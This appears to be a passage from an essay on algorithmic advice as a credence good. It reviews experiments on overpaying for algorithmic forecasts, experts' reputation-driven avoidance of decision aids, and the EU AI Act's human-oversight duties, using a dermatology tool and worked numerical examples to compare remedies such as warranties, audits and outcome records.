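*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people pay for advice and whether the advice is worth the price. In the first experiment, 311 students in Osaka saw graphs of 12 months of share prices and forecast each price 30 days later. They earned 20 points for a perfect forecast and lost a point for every percentage point of error. After ten forecasts, they stated the most they would pay for advice, between 0 and 10 points, and then forecast the same ten prices again.

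For each forecast, the computer drew a random price for the advice. Participants who bid at least that much received the advice and paid the computer's price, not their bid. This gave them a reason to bid what they thought the advice was worth, because bidding more could make them overpay and bidding less could make them miss advice they would have bought at that price.

Each participant could buy advice from only one source, which was a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students. Nobody knew in advance how accurate the source was.

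| Source of advice | Average bid | Average weight on advice | Improvement in forecasts with advice | Net change after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

Participants bid the most for advice from the algorithm, the least accurate of the three sources. That advice improved their forecasts by 0.07 points, compared with 0.50 points for a second attempt without advice. They lost money on all three sources and continued to overpay when they repeated the task after seeing their results.

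However, the evidence that people value algorithms more than experts is weak. The difference between the bids for the algorithm and the analysts was only marginally significant (p = 0.095). In the second experiment, with 201 participants, those who read the same descriptions of the two sources initially bid 3.03 for the algorithm and 3.75 for the experts in the first round. Participants also gave more weight to the experts' advice once they had bought it.

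The second experiment tested whether better feedback would stop people from overpaying. In each of 20 rounds, participants made a new bid and then saw the correct price, the errors of their own forecasts and of the advice, and how much they had gained or lost, whether or not they had bought the advice. Their bids fell slightly, but they still paid too much. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm's advice no longer measurably improved their forecasts, partly because their own first forecasts had become about 2 points better.

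Participants in this experiment overpaid for advice even though they could see its quality after every round, so overpaying does not prove that something is a credence good. They bid more for the algorithm after its advice had improved their forecasts, whether or not the improvement had been worth the price. They may also have found the benefit hard to see, because the typical gain was a percentage point or less, while their forecasts missed by roughly 5 to 8 points on average.

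The first experiment also found no significant relationship between how much people bid for advice and how much weight they gave it. So a firm whose staff follow an algorithm closely can't assume they think it is worth its price.

### Experts who avoid decision aids

A buyer might instead look at which tools the best experts use. This could mislead her, because experts have reasons unrelated to accuracy for using or avoiding an algorithm. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) cites evidence that patients and colleagues think less of physicians who rely on diagnostic aids. In that paper, the credence good is the expert's own service, and the customer judges the expert by whether he uses an algorithm.

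In their first experiment, 300 people on Mechanical Turk played in groups of three experts and three customers. One expert in each group diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time, and the other two did so 50% of the time. Customers could recognise each expert from round to round but did not know which one was more accurate. After ten rounds, experts could pay to raise their accuracy to 90%. Experts who did so charged each customer 10 coins more, and customers could see which experts had paid. In some groups, the payment improved the experts' own skills, and in others it bought an algorithmic aid that they were free to ignore.

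Able experts were as likely as less able experts to pay for skills but much less likely to rent the algorithm. In a second experiment, the able experts who avoided the algorithm were mainly those who thought customers would see renting it as a sign of low ability. When the last phase had only one round, so experts had no future reputation to protect, able and less able experts rented the algorithm equally often.

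Experts' avoidance of the algorithm probably did customers little harm. If experts follow their diagnoses and earn the same margin on both treatments, the experiment's numbers imply that the algorithm is worth about 10 coins per visit to an able expert's customers, which only just covers the extra charge. It is worth about 27 coins to a less able expert's customers. If the aid were more useful, the same concern for reputation could cost customers a lot.

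### What each remedy needs someone to observe

Warranties come closest to liability, which worked best in the laboratory. A developer could promise to refund a shop's annual fee of $10,000 if his forecasts miss by more than 20 customers on average. If his tool fails this test in one shop out of ten, the promise costs him an average of $1,000 per contract. A developer whose tool fails in six shops out of ten would expect to refund $6,000 per contract, so the shop can infer something about quality from the offer. The shop may pay more for this protection. In the laboratory, buyers paid about 10% more with liability as the only rule than with neither rule.

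To claim the refund, the shop has to prove what happened. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court often cannot measure whether a treatment worked, and that the result may depend on what the customer did. A warranty on forecast accuracy avoids the second problem, since a manager who ignores the advice doesn't change how accurate it was. But a lender could not use such a warranty to identify applicants the algorithm wrongly refused, because she never sees whether they would have repaid.

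Certification suits label credence goods because the buyer does not have to observe quality herself. An inspector can visit a farm and see whether it uses forbidden pesticides, whereas an algorithm's certifier needs correct answers for cases like the buyer's and has to test again when the developer changes the model. Hanaki and colleagues suggest standards for disclosing the accuracy, cost and net benefit of advice, but participants in their second experiment saw this information after every round and still overpaid. An average over thousands of forecasts might be easier to use than 20 separate results, though the experiment did not test this.

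Reputation works only if customers notice bad advice and remember or report who gave it. Buyers in the laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues knew only their own history with a seller, and the study leaves open whether a public record would work better. A public record of forecast errors could help a firm choose an algorithm. User ratings would be less useful if users judge advice by how confident it sounds, because averaging many ratings would not remove an error that most users share.

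To use a second opinion, a customer only needs to see whether two advisers agree. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model treats a second diagnosis as costly, but a second algorithm may cost almost nothing to consult. However, it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two algorithms each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and about 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each algorithm's errors come from a shared flaw, they agree on 91% of questions, but about 6% of those answers are wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

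Some remedies don't require anyone to observe quality. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors do not profit from the drugs they prescribe. Similarly, an investor could refuse advice from an algorithm whose owner earns commission on the funds it recommends. She would only need to know how the owner is paid. This removes a reason to mislead her, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like the dot algorithm's low estimates, from which nobody profited.

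## Policies that rely on people to assess algorithms

Laws on algorithms often require human oversight, in which a person checks an algorithm's output and can correct or overrule it. The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on people. The EU's newer AI Act also lists what the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. An overseer who can't tell how good the system's output is may approve its errors or replace correct outputs with wrong ones.

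### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops and sells a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, this includes enabling the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to a dermatologist whose clinic uses a tool to estimate from a photograph how likely a mole is to be cancerous.

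| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance | She knows that the tool works badly on blurred photographs |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much | She remembers that she may be accepting low scores too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She understands that a score of 15% means that about 15 in 100 such moles are cancerous |
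| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She orders a biopsy despite a low score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She switches the tool off when it gives every patient the same score |

The dermatologist can do some of these things without knowing how accurate the tool is. Anyone can press a stop button, and a short course can teach her what a score means. But to detect unexpected performance, she needs some idea of how well the tool should perform and how well it does. She also needs to know when to use her power to override it. Knowing about automation bias doesn't help much with this, because she can know that she may be relying on the tool too much without knowing in which cases. None of the five abilities concerns the accuracy of her own judgment.

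The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the clinic, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

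Biermann and colleagues remark in the 2025 version of their paper that Article 14 of the Commission's 2021 proposal discusses measures such as training and explanation but does not mention feedback. In the adopted text, Article 26 requires training and Article 14 refers to tools that help people interpret the output, but neither requires anyone to tell overseers whether earlier outputs were right. We could argue that nobody can detect "unexpected performance" without this information, but a provider could take the phrase to mean visible malfunctions, such as a tool that gives every patient the same score.

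In the dot experiment, the participants who received an explanation but no correct answers were in the situation most like that of an Article 14 overseer. They followed the biased algorithm less, but their estimates were no better than those of people without any aid. A trained dermatologist may do better, because she knows much more about moles than they knew about dots, but that needs to be tested.

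### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The dermatologist's tool would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

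Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that buys the tool in early 2028 could keep using it for years without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. However, the Commission's guidelines on the Act now have to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, so they could still recommend that overseers learn the outcomes of earlier cases.

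### What it takes to correct a biased system

Biermann and colleagues point out that using human oversight to correct a biased algorithm assumes the overseer can notice the bias, judge its direction and size, and know whether her own judgment is better. If she fails at any of these, her intervention can leave the error in place or make it worse.

Suppose that the dermatologist's tool estimates risk correctly on average for patients with light skin but 10 percentage points too low for patients with dark skin. The clinic takes a biopsy if the estimated risk is at least 20%. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to three patients who should all have a biopsy.

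| What the dermatologist does | Dark skin, true risk 25% | Dark skin, true risk 32% | Light skin, true risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every score | 15%, no biopsy | 22%, biopsy | 25%, biopsy |
| Subtracts 10 points for light skin | 15%, no biopsy | 22%, biopsy | 15%, no biopsy |
| Adds 3 points for dark skin | 18%, no biopsy | 25%, biopsy | 25%, biopsy |
| Ignores the tool for dark skin and uses her own estimates, which are 15 points too low | 10%, no biopsy | 17%, no biopsy | 25%, biopsy |
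| Adds 10 points for dark skin | 25%, biopsy | 32%, biopsy | 25%, biopsy |

If she does not notice the bias, the first patient goes without a biopsy. If she notices that similar moles get different scores on light and dark skin, she still has to work out which scores are wrong. If she wrongly concludes that the scores for light skin are too high, both the first and third patients go without biopsies. Adding 3 points to the scores for dark skin corrects them in the right direction, but not by enough to help.

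Her own estimates for patients with dark skin are even worse than the tool's, perhaps because most of the moles she saw during her training were on light skin. Ignoring the tool for these patients may seem cautious once she knows that it is biased against them, but then the second patient also goes without a biopsy. As in the dot experiment, comparing her estimates with the tool's would mislead her, because its 15% for the first patient looks too high next to her 10%.

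If she had an 80% chance of getting each of the four judgments right, given that she had got the earlier ones right, she would get all four right only 41% of the time. But she doesn't always need all four. For the first patient, adding any amount from 5 points up would have been enough, although adding too much would lead to unnecessary biopsies. And if she only suspects that the tool is unreliable for dark skin, she can order a biopsy, which shows whether the mole is cancerous. An overseer with access to a better test can make good use of a vague suspicion, but somebody who has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime has no such test.

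### Evidence on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that the policies rest on a flawed assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively and, as a result, make faulty and controversial algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them. He says this gives agencies and the public a false sense of security, and lets agencies and the companies that sell the algorithms avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

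This argument is partly about how organisations respond to a rule. If a clinic buys an unreliable tool only because a dermatologist will check it, more patients depend on her ability to catch its errors. Oversight could then increase the total harm even if she catches some of them.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether oversight makes people more willing to use an algorithm and whether it improves the resulting decisions. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked on a national mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. Before each block of five predictions, they chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average,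 and selected recommendations so that the two sources differed by at most two percentiles.

The researchers assigned 108 participants to submit their chosen source's predictions unchanged and let the other 184 adjust each recommendation before submitting it. Nobody learned during the experiment how accurate the predictions were. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its recommendations and 73% when they could. Those who could adjust recommendations were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

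This added confidence seems unjustified. Sele and Chugunova report that participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They describe the loss of accuracy after algorithmic recommendations as statistically insignificant, so the evidence that oversight made things worse is weaker than the paper's title suggests, though there is no sign that oversight helped.

The participants were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. This seems like the opposite of what an overseer should do, but the participants may not have been careless. Suppose a student's profile suggests a rank around the 70th percentile, but he had a bad day and came in at the 30th. The model's recommendation of 70 is off by 40, but nothing in the profile would make a participant doubt it. Participants had the same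 facts the model used, so its largest errors may have looked reasonable to them. This could explain why they didn't catch large errors more often than small ones, but not why they caught them less often.

The timing of the advice may also matter. In two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect advice affected their judgments, particularly if they saw it first. An organisation could therefore ask overseers to record their own judgment before they see the advice, but Article 14 does not require this.

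Neither of these studies closely matches the situation of a dermatologist who has treated patients for 20 years. Direct trials of oversight by professionals seem to be rare, but research on how professionals use algorithmic advice has similar results. Radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions, and most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. The duties in the AI Act have yet to take effect, so nobody can know how well people will carry them out.

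### What overseers can do without verifying accuracy

Human oversight has purposes other than accuracy. Sele and Chugunova mention that legislators also want it to preserve human agency, make somebody accountable for decisions and provide legal safeguards. Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing a woman's application for housing benefit because its data include income she no longer has. An official can hear her objection and correct the income without knowing how accurate the algorithm is in general. Article 26 makes such objections easier by requiring deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

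Holding people accountable for a task is less useful if they can't do it. A clinic can blame the dermatologist for a missed melanoma, but this doesn't help her detect a 10-point bias in the next patient's score. It could also make the algorithm's provider less keen to look for the bias, because the dermatologist would take the blame. Green's concern about companies and agencies avoiding responsibility applies most clearly to cases like this.

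Overseers can also catch gross errors. If the dot algorithm had recommended 6 dots instead of 600, every participant would have known it was wrong. A pharmacist would notice a recommended dose that was a hundred times too high. These errors may be rare, but preventing them can outweigh all the harm that oversight does in ordinary cases.

For example, suppose a system makes five absurd errors and 100 ordinary ones in 1,000 cases. An absurd error does 100 units of harm and an ordinary one does 1, so without oversight the total harm is 600 units. An overseer catches all the absurd errors but none of the ordinary ones, and adds 50 ordinary errors by overruling correct outputs. The total harm falls to 150 units, even though she makes more new errors than she corrects. A researcher who looked only at the share of correct decisions would conclude that she should leave the system alone.

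The dermatologist would do better still if she intervened only when an output was absurd or when she knew a relevant fact that the system lacked. If she learns that a mole has doubled in size since last month, and the tool has only today's photograph, she has a good reason to overrule a low score. People in the experiment by Sele and Chugunova had no such facts, so it didn't test how well they would use them.

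Biermann and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight in the 2025 version of their paper than they were in 2022. They suggest that people can be trusted to assess an imperfect algorithm if they have enough information and can understand why it makes errors. They base this on the arm with varying advice quality, where participants had both an explanation and the correct answers. Even if their suggestion is right, it applies only to overseers who learn the outcomes, and the AI Act does not ensure that they do.

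### Adding a second overseer

Remote biometric identification may involve matching a face on a camera to a person on a list. Article 14 also prohibits the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

As with a second algorithm, a second person helps less if both make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4. But if 10 of the faces look so similar to the person on the list that everybody confirms them, and each checker makes independent mistakes on 10 of the other 90, both will confirm about 11. This is still better than one checker. The task suits human oversight because people can compare the faces themselves. Two dermatologists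 with the same training would probably share more errors.

### Audits, user trials and outcome records

In 2022, Biermann and colleagues proposed that organisations put less emphasis on individual overseers and more on what they call collective oversight. An organisation could check whether the training data are representative and up to date, test the algorithm on difficult cases, and run controlled experiments with users before introducing the system. They see this as similar to Green's proposal to make institutions, rather than individuals, mainly responsible for overseeing government algorithms. Their experiment does not test any of these measures.

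The best argument for audits is that an organisation can combine cases from many users. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the tool is biased for dark-skinned patients whom it scores at 15%. If their true risk is 25%, the clinic needs the correct diagnosis for about 113 of them to detect the difference reliably (at the 5% level with 80% power). A dermatologist who sees two such patients a month would need almost five years. A chain of clinics with 20 such dermatologists would need less than three months.

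However, these patients fall below the threshold for a biopsy, so the clinic would not normally find out which of them have cancer. It could find out by offering biopsies to a random sample of people with lower scores, or by following them for years to see who falls ill. Without such data, an auditor could examine thousands of records and still not find the bias. Checking the training data would be easier. If they contained few photographs of dark skin, the auditor would have good reason to suspect bias but would not know how large it was.

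There is some evidence that audits can find flaws that individual users are likely to miss. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial bias in the health-care algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' recorded health. Such an audit requires data on race, which organisations often cannot freely use. The European Parliament and Council addressed this in the Omnibus by extending to deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Deployers may rely on this basis only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

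An audit of the algorithm alone does not show how good decisions will be when people use it. For example, a hospital that had tested only the AI from the chest X-ray experiment would probably have expected a large improvement, which did not occur. To measure the effect on decisions, the clinic could show dermatologists photographs of moles with known diagnoses, and randomly decide for each photograph whether they also see the tool's score. Comparing their accuracy with and without the score would show whether the tool helps them.

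The clinic may learn little from such a trial about harmless-looking moles that turn out to be cancerous, because it has diagnoses mainly for moles that looked suspicious enough to biopsy. Users' behaviour can also change after the trial. The radiologists who used an AI to detect blood clots rejected far fewer of its flags by the second year, so a trial in the first month would have been a poor guide to how they used it later.

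To follow such changes, an organisation needs to record what the overseer thought, what the system recommended, what she decided and how the case turned out. The logs that Article 26 requires are generated automatically by the system, so they may contain the recommendations but not the outcomes. The minimum retention period of six months may also be too short, because a melanoma that the dermatologist misses may take longer to be discovered.

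With complete records, the clinic could find out when its dermatologists should overrule the tool. Suppose they overruled it in 100 yes-or-no cases and noted their reasons. The invented figures below show who was right.

| Reason for overruling the tool | Cases | Dermatologist right | Tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the tool lacked, such as recent growth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| A different impression of the photograph | 80 | 20 | 60 |
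| Total | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The dermatologists would be right in 75 cases if they overruled the tool only when they knew a fact that it lacked, compared with 65 if they never overruled it and 35 now. From the totals alone, the clinic might conclude that they should never overrule it. An individual dermatologist with five of these cases has too few to see when overruling the tool helps. The clinic can see this only if it learns the diagnosis in every case, including those in which the dermatologist decided against a biopsy.

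There is good evidence that showing people the correct answers can improve their decisions, as in the dot experiment, but much less on whether organisations that keep records of correct answers act on them. A city could have learned from its own pilot that its restaurant inspectors' overrides did not improve decisions, but a team of researchers had to do the analysis.

Institutional review adds a decision about whether to use the system at all. In the dermatologist's case, the clinic might have to show an independent board that its staff catch the tool's errors before using it on patients. The board could refuse permission, limit the tool to patients for whom it works well, or demand a new trial when the provider changes it. This would answer Green's objection that oversight policies leave faulty algorithms in place. Whether such boards would make good decisions is still largely untested.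 Their members might approve weak evidence because the clinic has already paid for the tool, or reject a useful tool because they would be blamed for its errors but get no credit for its successes.

The board also needs someone to know the correct answers for at least a sample of cases. A clinic can get them by taking more biopsies, but a court cannot observe what defendants it kept in jail would have done if released. The court can instead compare stricter and more lenient judges who hear similar cases, though the result depends on how similar the cases are.
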